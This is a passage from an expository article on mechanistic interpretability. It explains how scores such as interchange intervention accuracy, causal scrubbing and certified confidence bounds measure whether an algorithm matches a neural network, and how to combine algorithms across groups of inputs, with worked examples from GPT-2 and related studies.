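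Congruity can therefore indicate whether two networks share an algorithm before anyone has identified it. If a small model and a large one score highly, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both. They can also use it to compare tasks within a model. In GPT-2, predicting a full stop or a closing bracket resembled identifying parts of speech more than predicting words in general did.

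But a high score doesn't identify the algorithm. The level of detail also depends on how researchers alter the networks to make variants, so two networks could count as the same at one level and different at another. Because the procedure only compares activations, it provides weaker evidence than a swap does.

### Whether stricter tests would leave only one

Researchers could require proof that nothing outside an account affects the output. This requirement rules out both formulas for the five-neuron network. Setting W to true makes the output true whatever U and V are, so "either but not both" fails. Setting U to false on the input (1, 0) makes W false even though A is true and B is false, so "one without the other" also fails. An account with all five neurons as variables passes, but it is the network itself. A strict enough test may leave a single explanation only because it eliminates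 every short one.

A less drastic option is to look for an intervention that separates the remaining candidates. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove when this can work and how many trials it takes. They define a quantity D* that measures how much information one trial provides, on average, to distinguish the actual network from the most similar one for which a claim would be false. If α is the acceptable probability of wrongly confirming the claim, the average number of trials that a test needs to be sure of confirming a true claim is at least

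$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, this comes to about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, and researchers need a different kind of experiment. For example, the paper describes two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produce identical outputs. Input and output data cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

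The same researchers also point to claims that don't require uniqueness. For example, the claim that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer stays true however many such sets exist. The researchers confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

### "The algorithm the network runs"

The phrase "the algorithm the network runs" implies that there is exactly one. Researchers support such claims with swaps and similar tests, but several non-equivalent algorithms can pass all of these tests, which then give no reason to choose one over the others. A sceptic can conclude that nobody knows which algorithm the network runs, or go further and argue that there is no fact to know. The five-neuron network supports the stronger conclusion, at least for short algorithms, because everything about it is known and there is still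 no reason to call one formula *the* algorithm rather than the other.

One reply is the pragmatic position, described by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. Someone who wants to predict the effect of changing U can rely on "either but not both" and ignore W and Z.

This works well for prediction, but people who want to remove a behaviour need to know about the alternatives. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that names the right person 86.7% of the time on its own. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. Someone who removed only one of these connections, thinking it was essential, would barely have changed the model's behaviour.

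Another reply is to choose the simplest algorithm, which would exclude needlessly complicated accounts but often leaves ties. The 159 mappings for XOR were already minimal. Simplicity also depends on which operations count as basic. If "not" is a separate step, "either but not both" takes four operations and "one without the other" takes five, but both take three if "and not" is a single operation.

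Training networks to be simpler doesn't reliably help either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that methods for making small networks sparse were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit, whereas wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one algorithm as a description, but it doesn't make the other matches false.

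Méloux and colleagues also compare this situation to one in physics. Lagrangian mechanics derives the path of a ball from the difference between its kinetic and potential energy, and Hamiltonian mechanics derives it from a function of position and momentum, usually the total energy. Both predict the same path, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Few people would conclude from the existence of two formulations that mechanics fails to explain the ball's motion.

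The comparison with physics is a good defence of equivalent algorithms. Physicists can normally translate a problem from one formulation to the other, much as De Morgan's laws translate one formula into another. But "either but not both" and "one without the other" are not interchangeable in this way. Some networks implement only one of them, so choosing between them is partly a factual question about the network.

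Accepting both formulas as explanations of the five-neuron network requires explanatory pluralism, the view that a single thing can have several correct explanations that serve different purposes. Pluralism also allows a general account of modular addition that covers both the clock and the pizza, alongside a more detailed account of each. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defends the view that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. This may seem to conflict with pluralism, but more than one explanation can fit a model equally well, as both formulas fit the five-neuron network perfectly.

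Researchers can usually defend the claim that a network runs *an* algorithm at a stated location and level of detail. To call it *the* algorithm, they would also have to show that every other algorithm that fits at that level is equivalent to it.

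## What an imperfect score measures

Most algorithms that researchers test on a trained network pass some swaps and fail others. If 70% of the swaps give the predicted output, the algorithm might be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or it might be unreliable on all inputs, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Three choices behind every score

Approximate abstraction turns the all-or-nothing abstraction equation into a matter of degree. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues wrote the general form of such a score as

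$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(A_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The two expressions inside Sim are the two sides of the abstraction equation. Researchers have to choose Sim, which compares the two sides; P, the probability distribution from which they draw the interventions; and S, which combines the comparisons into a single number, usually by averaging them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the worst case instead. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and S is the average.

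An example from the same paper shows how much these choices matter. A network adds two whole numbers correctly, but the algorithm uses only multiples of ten, so it rounds both numbers down before adding them. For 17 + 25, the network's answer, 42, rounds down to 40, while the algorithm computes 10 + 20 = 30. The algorithm's result is 10 too low whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits.

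| Comparison | How the results are combined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer or not | average | 55% agreement |
| Size of the error | average | 4.5 |
| Size of the error | worst case | 10 |

If every number in the test ended in a digit below 5, no carry would occur and the algorithm would score perfectly on all three measures.

The choice of interventions has a similar effect on real networks. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of the 256 units' values with values from another image. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. In another comparison at 50%, agreement was 67.4% when only the top answer had to match, and 57.8% on a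 measure that compared the probabilities of all the answers.

### Two ways to score 70%

Even with all three choices fixed, very different networks can get the same score. For example, we could test every pair drawn from 1,000 inputs and count a pair as passing only if the swaps in both directions give the predicted output. Two such networks could each pass on 70% of the pairs.

In the first network, the algorithm holds on a fixed set of inputs, and a pair passes only if both inputs are in that set. If the set contains a share *f* of the inputs, about *f*² of the pairs pass. Since 0.837² is about 0.70, a score of 0.70 means the algorithm holds on about 837 of the 1,000 inputs and fails on the other 163.

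In the second network, each pair has a 70% chance of passing, independently of the others. A set of 25 inputs contains 300 pairs, so the chance that all of them pass is 0.7³⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 inputs, so we expect roughly 1,600 sets in which every pair passes. For sets of 27 inputs, the expected number is 0.03. The largest fully consistent set therefore has about 25 inputs.

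Someone predicting whether a randomly chosen pair will pass would do equally well on both networks. But if they learned which inputs the algorithm covers in the first network, they could predict every result. They could not do better than 70% on the second network, and the algorithm does not describe that network on any sizeable group of inputs.

Other patterns can give 70%. For example, the inputs could form two groups of about 816 and 184, where swaps always work within a group and never between groups.

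### Success by chance

A swap outside the covered set always fails in these examples, but in practice it can succeed by luck. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the algorithm predicts that half the swaps will change it. If the alignment uses activations that the network ignores, swapping them never changes the answer. The result then matches the algorithm's prediction for the other half of the swaps, and the alignment scores 50%.

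If a share *q* of the swaps work as the algorithm claims and the rest do nothing, the score is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$$

An IIA of 70% then means *q* is only 40%. If the successful swaps again come from a fixed set of inputs, the set has about 632 members rather than 837, because 0.632² is 0.40. The problem is worse if few swaps should change the answer. If only one in ten should, swaps that do nothing still score 90%.

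A score of 70% is much more impressive in the addition task because it has many possible answers. With numbers from 1 to 10, a swap of P = X + Y that has no effect gives the predicted output only if the base and source inputs have the same sum, as 6.7% of pairs do. An alignment that copies X but not Y scores 10%.

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues dealt with this problem by identifying "impactful pairs", for which the swap should change the output according to the algorithm. A swap that does nothing fails on all of these pairs. But on a yes-or-no task, an alignment whose swaps always reverse the answer would pass on all of them, so researchers also need pairs for which the answer should stay the same.

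### Mapping where an algorithm holds

Researchers can see which inputs an algorithm covers by drawing a graph with a point for each input and a line between two inputs if the swaps in both directions succeed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this the interchangeability graph in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Every swap succeeds within a clique, which is a set of points that are all connected to each other, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction on those inputs, at least for the swaps tested.

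In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used the size of the largest clique as their main measure. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", and tested 13 candidate variables on 1,000 examples that the model got right. The best variable was the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, whose largest clique had 383 examples. The largest cliques for the other 12 had 55 to 214. In an older type of network that did the task poorly, no clique had more than 25 examples.

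They preferred cliques to a count of successful pairs because only a clique fully satisfies the definition of abstraction. They also required each clique to contain at least one impactful pair, which rules out sets in which no swap should change anything. This is a weak safeguard, because the other pairs could still succeed without the variable having any effect.

Cliques are also too rigid a measure, because a single failed pair can exclude an input. Suppose random noise makes 1% of the pairs among the 837 covered inputs fail. The largest clique among those inputs then has at most about 335 of them, even though the algorithm is still right on 99% of the pairs. Finding the largest clique can also take an impractical amount of computation. Li and colleagues therefore look for sets in which at least 98% of the pairs pass. This standard would accept all 837 inputs despite the noise, while the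 network with random failures would still have no acceptable set much larger than 30.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for whether two tokens are the same or different. A DAS search for the final answer at an early location in the network reached an IIA of about 78%. The graph showed that the swaps worked among inputs for which "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer is C, so the location may hold C rather than the final answer. If it held only C, and A, B and C were each true half the time, the expected IIA would be 81%, close to the measured 78%.

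Another experiment used prompts in which ten people each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The proposed variable was the list position of the sentence the question is about. In Gemma-2 2B, only 24% of the pairs passed. The well-connected inputs were mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one, and the algorithm failed on questions about the middle of the list.

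Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which new prompts the algorithm would cover. Using only the position, they could select prompts with an IIA of 90%, and using features of the model's activations raised this to 98%. This is good evidence that the failures are not random, because random failures could not be predicted.

A well-connected set can still be uninformative. In a third experiment, the variable was the language spoken in a city, and the learned subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%. The graph contained dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a swap that has no effect counts as a success. The high scores within these groups are therefore almost no evidence that the subspace represents language.

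An interchangeability graph can also suggest how to repair an account, for instance by adding a variable that distinguishes the groups.

### Resampling what should not matter

An account of a network also implies that some activations don't matter, which IIA doesn't test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing this. The method replaces activations only in ways that should leave the output unchanged if the account is right, then measures how well the network still performs.

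For example, a network receives three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), causal scrubbing does the following:

1. It replaces A's activation with one from a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
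2. It replaces B's activation with one from another random input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. It replaces C's activation with one from any random input.
4. It lets D compute its result from these replacements.

The full method applies the same rule at every step from the output back to the inputs, so it also randomises the numbers that are not supposed to affect A and B.

Redwood Research tests the claim that part C carries no information relevant to the task by replacing C's activations with those from other inputs, instead of with zeros or averages. The claim can be true even if the network can't do without C. Setting C to zero could disrupt the network simply because later layers never normally receive a zero there.

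Researchers often report how much of its advantage over guessing a network keeps after the replacements. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 81.5% on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time, the network has kept 70% of its advantage. Like an IIA of 70%, this figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the losses come from a few kinds of input or from all of them. Improvements on some inputs can also cancel out failures on others, because the method compares average performance before and after the replacements.

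Causal scrubbing is stricter than IIA because it tests the parts that the account leaves out, but more lenient because it only tests whether the account groups the inputs correctly. It never changes a variable of the algorithm to check whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is not enough to rule out every false account. In the extreme case, someone could propose an account in which every activation matters and stores the whole input. The method then has nothing to replace, so the account keeps 100% of the performance without explaining anything.

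### Certified scores

Researchers usually estimate a score from a sample of swaps, which adds another source of uncertainty. If they fix the number of swaps *n* in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error at 95% confidence of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 100 swaps, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 70% is compatible with a true value anywhere from 56% to 84%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

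This formula doesn't hold if researchers keep checking the results and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which are ranges designed to have a 95% chance of containing the true score throughout the experiment, so researchers can stop at any time. The simplest version almost doubles the margin for 100 swaps, to 26 points.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the results arrive. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Researchers can rule out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units. With the milder swaps, this method needed 93 tests to certify that the compressed digit network agrees with the original at least 90% of the time,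 while the simpler version needed 1,219.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the score still applies to the original distribution. This helps find failures, but it roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify one highly accurate network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), an earlier proposal, applied statistical tests to six published circuits, including tests of whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour and has no unnecessary parts.

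A certificate makes the score more reliable but doesn't explain it. The two imaginary networks above would both receive a certificate for about 70%. Asiaee notes that the method cannot establish whether an account captures the network's real causal structure.

### Dormant pathways

A score can also be too high because the swap makes the network do something it doesn't normally do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with a learned subspace, by the same mechanism as in the false match with the carried 1. The subspace combines a "disconnected" direction, whose value differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" one, whose value is the same for both inputs but could change the output.

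Suppose a network's state has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant, and the output equals the second. The state is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source. The learned direction is halfway between the two coordinates:

| Part of the source state copied into the base run | Resulting state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The learned direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
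| The direction at right angles to it, (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying along the learned direction changes the output, although copying the whole state does not.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are common in a transformer layer's MLP, which expands the running vector and then compresses it. In GPT-2 small, the MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded vector are disconnected. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to store the position of a name, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that appeared to store the position, and further experiments supported this finding. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

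The same numbers would also result if the network used both diagonal directions in the table, whose effects of +1 and −1 normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this interpretation is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of real mechanisms that cancel exactly.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other developers of DAS argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

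*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) has since shown that the problem extends well beyond the original cases. It compares the effect of each learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same location, which requires no training. It proves that for small changes, the effects of directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole state, as +1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions move the output the opposite way.

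DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole state. On one published benchmark, its typical score was two to three times as high. In a small language model that judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. DAS also had the larger effect at most locations inside the networks, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

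Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS is usually trained to find a subspace that makes the predicted answer as probable as possible, so training favors larger effects even after the effect matches what the network does. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

Their result supports Wu and colleagues' claim that training is largely responsible, but it also supports Makelov and colleagues' claim that a successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the subspace. IIA can also conceal the problem because it measures only whether the predicted answer ranked first, not how far the swap overshot.

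Researchers can guard against inflated effects by reporting two results together, one from copying the whole state and one from copying only the learned subspace. This comparison is simplest when the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce the source input's answer, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. It is less useful for an intermediate variable such as P in the addition network. The algorithm predicts 14 for that swap, but copying the whole state just before the output gives the source's answer, 15, even if the algorithm is correct.

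## Using different algorithms for different inputs

If an algorithm matches a network on some inputs but not others, a different algorithm may match it on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues tested this idea on the GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers. They measured which inputs each of several simple algorithms matched the model on, then combined the algorithms into one account that applies each to its own set of inputs.

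### Seven candidates for one sum

The researchers fine-tuned the model until it added any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They then wrote seven algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable P. The algorithms differ in how much of the addition is done once P is computed.

| P | Output | What the algorithm claims about a layer |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone (three algorithms) | P plus the other two numbers | The number is still separate |
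| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z (three algorithms) | P plus the remaining number | The network has added two numbers |
| X + Y + Z (one algorithm) | P | The network has added all three |

For each algorithm, they used DAS to look for P in the residual stream after each of the 12 layers. They tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and got similar results with all three.

Up to layer 4, swaps of X, Y or Z alone had a high IIA, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only swaps of the full sum still worked. The change between these layers was gradual, and only the algorithm with the full sum matched the network completely. X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so it has access to X but not to Z when it processes Y.

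The full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet computed it. A subspace that holds X, Y and Z separately passes the test just as well, so Pîslar and colleagues treat the full-sum algorithm as the trivial model.

The partial sums have a milder form of the same weakness. If a subspace stores X and Y separately, copying both makes every swap of X + Y succeed, even though the network has not added them. If swaps of X alone and Y alone stop working, that is better evidence that the network has added them.

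Pîslar and colleagues infer from the intermediate scores that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. Average scores don't establish this, because the failures could be spread across all inputs, or the network could mix several methods on every input.

### Splitting the inputs

A combined model is built from several algorithms that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. It divides the possible inputs into groups and assigns each group to one algorithm. For any input, only the intermediate variables of the assigned algorithm take a value, and all the others are set to "null".

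Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a combined model that depends on the size of X:

$$O=\begin{cases}P_{XY}+Z & \text{if } X\le 3\\ X+P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3<X\le 6\\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X>6\end{cases}$$

Here are three inputs, one from each group:

| Input | X + Y | Y + Z | X + Y + Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 4) | 7 | null | null | 11 |
| (5, 3, 8) | null | 11 | null | 16 |
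| (9, 1, 6) | null | null | 16 | 16 |

This is an invented example, and nobody found that GPT-2 divides its inputs in this way.

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1-\frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have an X above 6, so the strength is 0.6.

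Increasing an account's strength usually lowers its faithfulness, which the researchers measure by IIA. Leaving every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but a strength of 0, while applying "add X and Y first" to every input gives a strength of 1 but an IIA only as high as that algorithm's overall score. To balance the two, researchers can set a minimum IIA, λ, and cover as many inputs as they can without going below it.

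To decide which inputs go where, Pîslar and colleagues build a graph for each algorithm. It resembles the interchangeability graph, except that a pair counts as half a success if only one of its two swaps works. They then assign the inputs as follows:

1. For each algorithm, they rank the unassigned inputs by how many successful swaps each takes part in.
2. They add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
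3. They compare the groups, keep the largest and assign it to its algorithm.
4. They remove those inputs and repeat the process until no algorithm can take any more.

The researchers assign the remaining inputs to the trivial model. The paper wrongly describes the second step as adding inputs until the IIA "exceeds" λ. They need to stop before it falls below λ, which is the condition in the paper's pseudocode.

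A small example in the paper uses only the numbers 1 and 2, which gives eight inputs, and sets λ to 0.4. One algorithm has an IIA of 0.29 over all eight inputs but 0.45 over five of them, so it is assigned those five. The other algorithm has no successful swaps among the remaining three, so they are assigned to the trivial model. The strength is 5/8, or about 62%.

This procedure is greedy because it takes the largest group available at each step and never revises earlier choices. A better assignment may exist, so the reported strengths are lower bounds for the alignments the researchers used.

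### How much the combinations covered

For the addition task, the researchers studied layer 7 and set λ to 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At 90% and above, combinations covered more inputs than any of their parts alone. For instance, combining Z with Y + Z covered more inputs than either variable, and combining all the variables covered the most. At 80%, the combinations no longer had an advantage.

The procedure starts with the largest group of inputs that any single algorithm can cover and only adds to it, so a combination can never cover less than its best member. It is therefore unsurprising that the combinations came out ahead. The important questions are how much more they cover and how much of that increase would appear even if the alignments were useless.

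The other experiment makes this easier to check, because it has only 64 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions of the form

$$\mathrm{op}_1\big(\mathrm{op}_2(X)\ \mathrm{B}\ \mathrm{op}_3(Y)\big)$$

X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each op either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. One natural algorithm computes X′ = op₂(X) and Y′ = op₃(Y), joins them with B, and applies op₁ last. The other uses De Morgan's laws to apply op₁ to each part before joining them, so it computes V = op₁(X′). The table shows how many inputs some of these variables covered at layer 10 when every swap within a group had to succeed.

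| Variables | Share of the 64 inputs |
|---|---|
| X, op₂, X′ or V alone | 50% or less |
| X and X′ | 75% |
| op₂ and X′ | 75% |
| op₂ and V | 88% |

With λ at 80%, every single variable and every combination covered all 64 inputs.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because an alignment whose swaps had no effect on the network would match them. In half of the inputs, X cannot affect the answer, because "X′ and Y′" is false whenever Y′ is false, and "X′ or Y′" is true whenever Y′ is true. Among those 32 inputs, the algorithm predicts that swapping X will not change the answer, so swaps with no effect all succeed. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have the same value of X′, so swapping X′ between them should not change the answer either. An alignment with no effect would therefore cover 50% of the inputs with X alone and 75% with X and X′, the same as the best results that the study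 reports for them.

The alignments had some effect, since each variable reached an overall IIA of at least 80%, while swaps that do nothing would reach about 75%. Together, op₂ and V covered 56 inputs, and swaps that do nothing could cover at most 48. The 88% is therefore some evidence for the combined account, but the 75% is almost none.

Geiger and colleagues warned in 2020 that successful swaps mean little if all the inputs in a group share the same value of the variable. Pîslar and colleagues' procedure does not exclude such groups. It also doesn't require at least one swap in each group to change the answer, a condition Geiger and colleagues used in 2021. The addition task is less vulnerable to this problem because only 10% of the inputs share any given value of X.

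### Using failures to find missing variables

The greedy procedure needs a list of candidate algorithms from the start. Li and colleagues developed a method that can begin with one poor candidate and improve it. They sort the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps succeed, then look for what distinguishes the groups. Any recognisable difference may be a variable that the algorithm lacks.

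They tried this on the GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", starting with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At the early location where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78, the inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. They therefore added the variable D = (A and B) and found a nearly perfect match for it at layer 7 and a weaker one at layer 5.

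They then sorted the inputs again, using the weaker match for D. In one of the groups, A was always false, so they added A as a separate variable. After two rounds, they had worked back from the final answer to the full formula, in which A and B give D, and D and C give the answer.

The high scores within these groups are weaker evidence than they seem. If D is true, the answer is always true, so copying the answer between two such inputs should change nothing. If A is false, D is always false, so copying D should also change nothing. Swaps in these groups would succeed even if the location had nothing to do with the variable. The groups were useful clues, but the real support came from separate searches, which found C at the first location and A at the second.

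The researchers also knew the formula and could label every input with the values of A, B and C, which they could not do with an unfamiliar network. A classifier trained on the network's own features can separate the groups without these labels, but someone still has to work out what the difference means. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an existing description of the task, and that they mostly tested algorithms with a single variable.

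They conclude that the network uses "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". The nearly perfect match for D supports the first formula. However, they report searches only for A, B, C and D, not for "A or C" or "B or C". As with the two formulas for XOR, a match for one formula at one layer doesn't rule out a match for another formula elsewhere.

On the task with ten people and ten drinks, only 24% of all pairs passed in both directions. The figure rose to 81% among new prompts selected by the position of the relevant sentence, and to 97% among prompts selected with the network's features, though that second rule is much harder to state. Both rules identify inputs where the algorithm holds, but neither describes how the network handles the middle of the list. Another algorithm would have to cover the remaining inputs.

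The experiment on the languages of cities shows that researchers can predict a group's members without having a good account of the group. A classifier predicted with 90% accuracy whether a new city belonged to the English-speaking group, the Spanish-speaking group or neither, although the subspace had an overall IIA of only 14.3%. The classifier's accuracy shows that the network's activations distinguish the languages, but not that the learned subspace represents language in the way the algorithm describes.

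### Swaps between groups

Pîslar and colleagues score only swaps between inputs in the same group. In their example with the size of X, 66% of all pairs combine inputs from different groups, so the procedure never scores them. If a combined model has *n* groups of equal size, the procedure tests only about 1/*n* of the pairs. If each input has its own group, no pairs remain to test, so no swap could reveal a mistake.

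The definition of a combined model gives no clear prediction for the missing swaps. For example, if the base input is (2, 5, 4) and the source is (5, 3, 8), the algorithm for the base adds X + Y to Z, but X + Y is null on the source, and "null + 4" is not a number. The network, however, has activations in the subspace for X + Y on every input, so copying them from the source will still produce an answer, which the combined model does not predict.

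One could repair the definition by giving every variable a value on every input and using the groups only to decide which variable determines the output. In the example, X + Y would be 8 on the source, so the predicted answer after the swap would be 8 + 4 = 12. But this makes the stronger claim that the network computes X + Y even on inputs where it supposedly adds Y and Z first. The graph would probably contain failures for those inputs, since the researchers introduced the groups because one algorithm did not hold for all inputs.

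A combined model with a score of 100% is exact only for interventions whose base and source inputs belong to the same group. Input-restricted abstraction normally allows any input as the source, and an exact abstraction has to agree with the network on every intervention in the stated set. The swaps between groups that the score leaves out are arguably artificial. If the network handles two inputs differently, activations from one need not make sense in the other, so it is fair not to count these swaps as failures.

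The alignments may also violate constructive abstraction, which requires each variable to have its own activations. The researchers learned a subspace for each variable separately and reused it in the combined model, so the subspaces for X + Y and Y + Z could overlap. Learning all the subspaces together could prevent this. It could also increase coverage, because each subspace would only have to work for its own group of inputs.

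### Groups that arise by chance

Researchers who search for a group of inputs on which an algorithm succeeds will usually find one. If they score the algorithm on the same swaps they used to choose the group, the result will be too favourable.

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues checked their largest groups against what chance would produce. If each pair of their 2,678 examples had a 50% chance of passing, the expected number of fully consistent groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth. Their largest group had 98 members, too many for chance alone to explain. The group also had a theme, since it contained only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, such as "pug" as opposed to "dog".

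Pîslar and colleagues used every possible input, so there are no new inputs to test their groups on. They could still have compared the result with a control, for example by running the same procedure on alignments learned for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues' tests on new prompts are stronger evidence that a result is not due to chance.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) included a control of this kind in a related experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They grouped inputs according to which connections in a language model contributed to the answer, then searched for a circuit for each group. As the control, they also split the inputs at random. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained when they replaced everything outside a circuit with values from another prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit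 does as well as the full model, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

One experiment used a mixture of two tasks, naming the person who receives an object and continuing a repeated sequence, and sorted the inputs to GPT-2 into seven groups. Each group contained examples of only one task, and its circuit worked well on that task and hardly at all on the other. The random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both. In this case, the groups clearly reflected a difference inside the network.

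The results were less clear within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people in the sentence. They compared 136 pairs of versions by testing each version's circuit on the other version:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one circuit worked on the other version | 86 |
| Neither circuit worked on the other version | 7 |

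Grouping the inputs by their connections produced a clear boundary between the two versions in four of the last seven pairs, and a weaker boundary in a fifth pair. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. Without the random splits as a control, many of the apparent differences between groups could have been mistaken for separate mechanisms.

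### Is a patchwork one algorithm?

A combined model can still describe the network with a single algorithm, because any finite collection of algorithms can be written as one algorithm with a case rule that selects which part applies to each input. The model with three ranges of X, for example, is a single program with two "if" statements. People ordinarily consider a program for finding the absolute value of a number to be one algorithm, even though it treats negative numbers differently.

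If an algorithm can have any number of cases, the claim that one algorithm describes a network is empty, because a lookup table with one case for each input would always satisfy it. A combined algorithm is therefore better judged by its length, and by whether its rule for choosing between cases corresponds to something in the network, than by the number of algorithms it combines.

The greedy procedure produces a list that assigns each input to a group, rather than a short rule such as "X is at most 3". An arbitrary assignment of 1,000 inputs to three groups takes about 1,600 bits to record, while a table of the answers to all 1,000 sums takes about 4,800. For the 64 logical expressions, the assignment takes about 101 bits and the table only 64. The list provides information about intermediate steps that the table lacks, but an account whose case rule is longer than a table of the answers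 has not simplified much. Researchers would first need to find a short rule that reproduces the groups, as Li and colleagues did with the positions of sentences.

A short rule for which algorithm applies to which input could be only the researchers' summary of where their account works, but some networks do compute such a rule. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies transformers that predict the next token in sequences where each token depends on one a certain number of places back, called the lag. The lag can vary between sequences. The paper describes a three-layer transformer that scores every possible lag by how well it fits the sequence so far, then copies the token at the best-scoring lag. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method. Choosing the lag is one of the steps such a network performs, so it would be odd to say that it has a separate algorithm for each lag.

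We can use swaps to test whether a network makes a choice like this. Suppose we add a variable G to the addition example to record the group. We again use (2, 5, 4) as the base and (5, 3, 8) as the source, so Y + Z is 11 on the source.

| Copied from the source | How the algorithm computes the output | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Y + Z only | G is unchanged, so it adds X + Y and Z | 7 + 4 = 11 |
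| G and Y + Z | G has changed, so it adds X and Y + Z | 2 + 11 = 13 |

If the network's answer changed to 13 only when both values were copied, the case rule would have a counterpart in the network. Neither Pîslar and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test. Li and colleagues' classifiers are probes, so they show that activations contain information about the groups but cannot show that the network uses it.

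A case rule can also reflect how a network works without having a variable of its own. ARC's two-neuron network doesn't store a region number, but it weights its inputs differently in six regions, depending on which neurons ReLU sets to zero. Every network built only from weighted sums and ReLU can be described exactly in this way, but the description is usually too long to be useful because there are so many regions.

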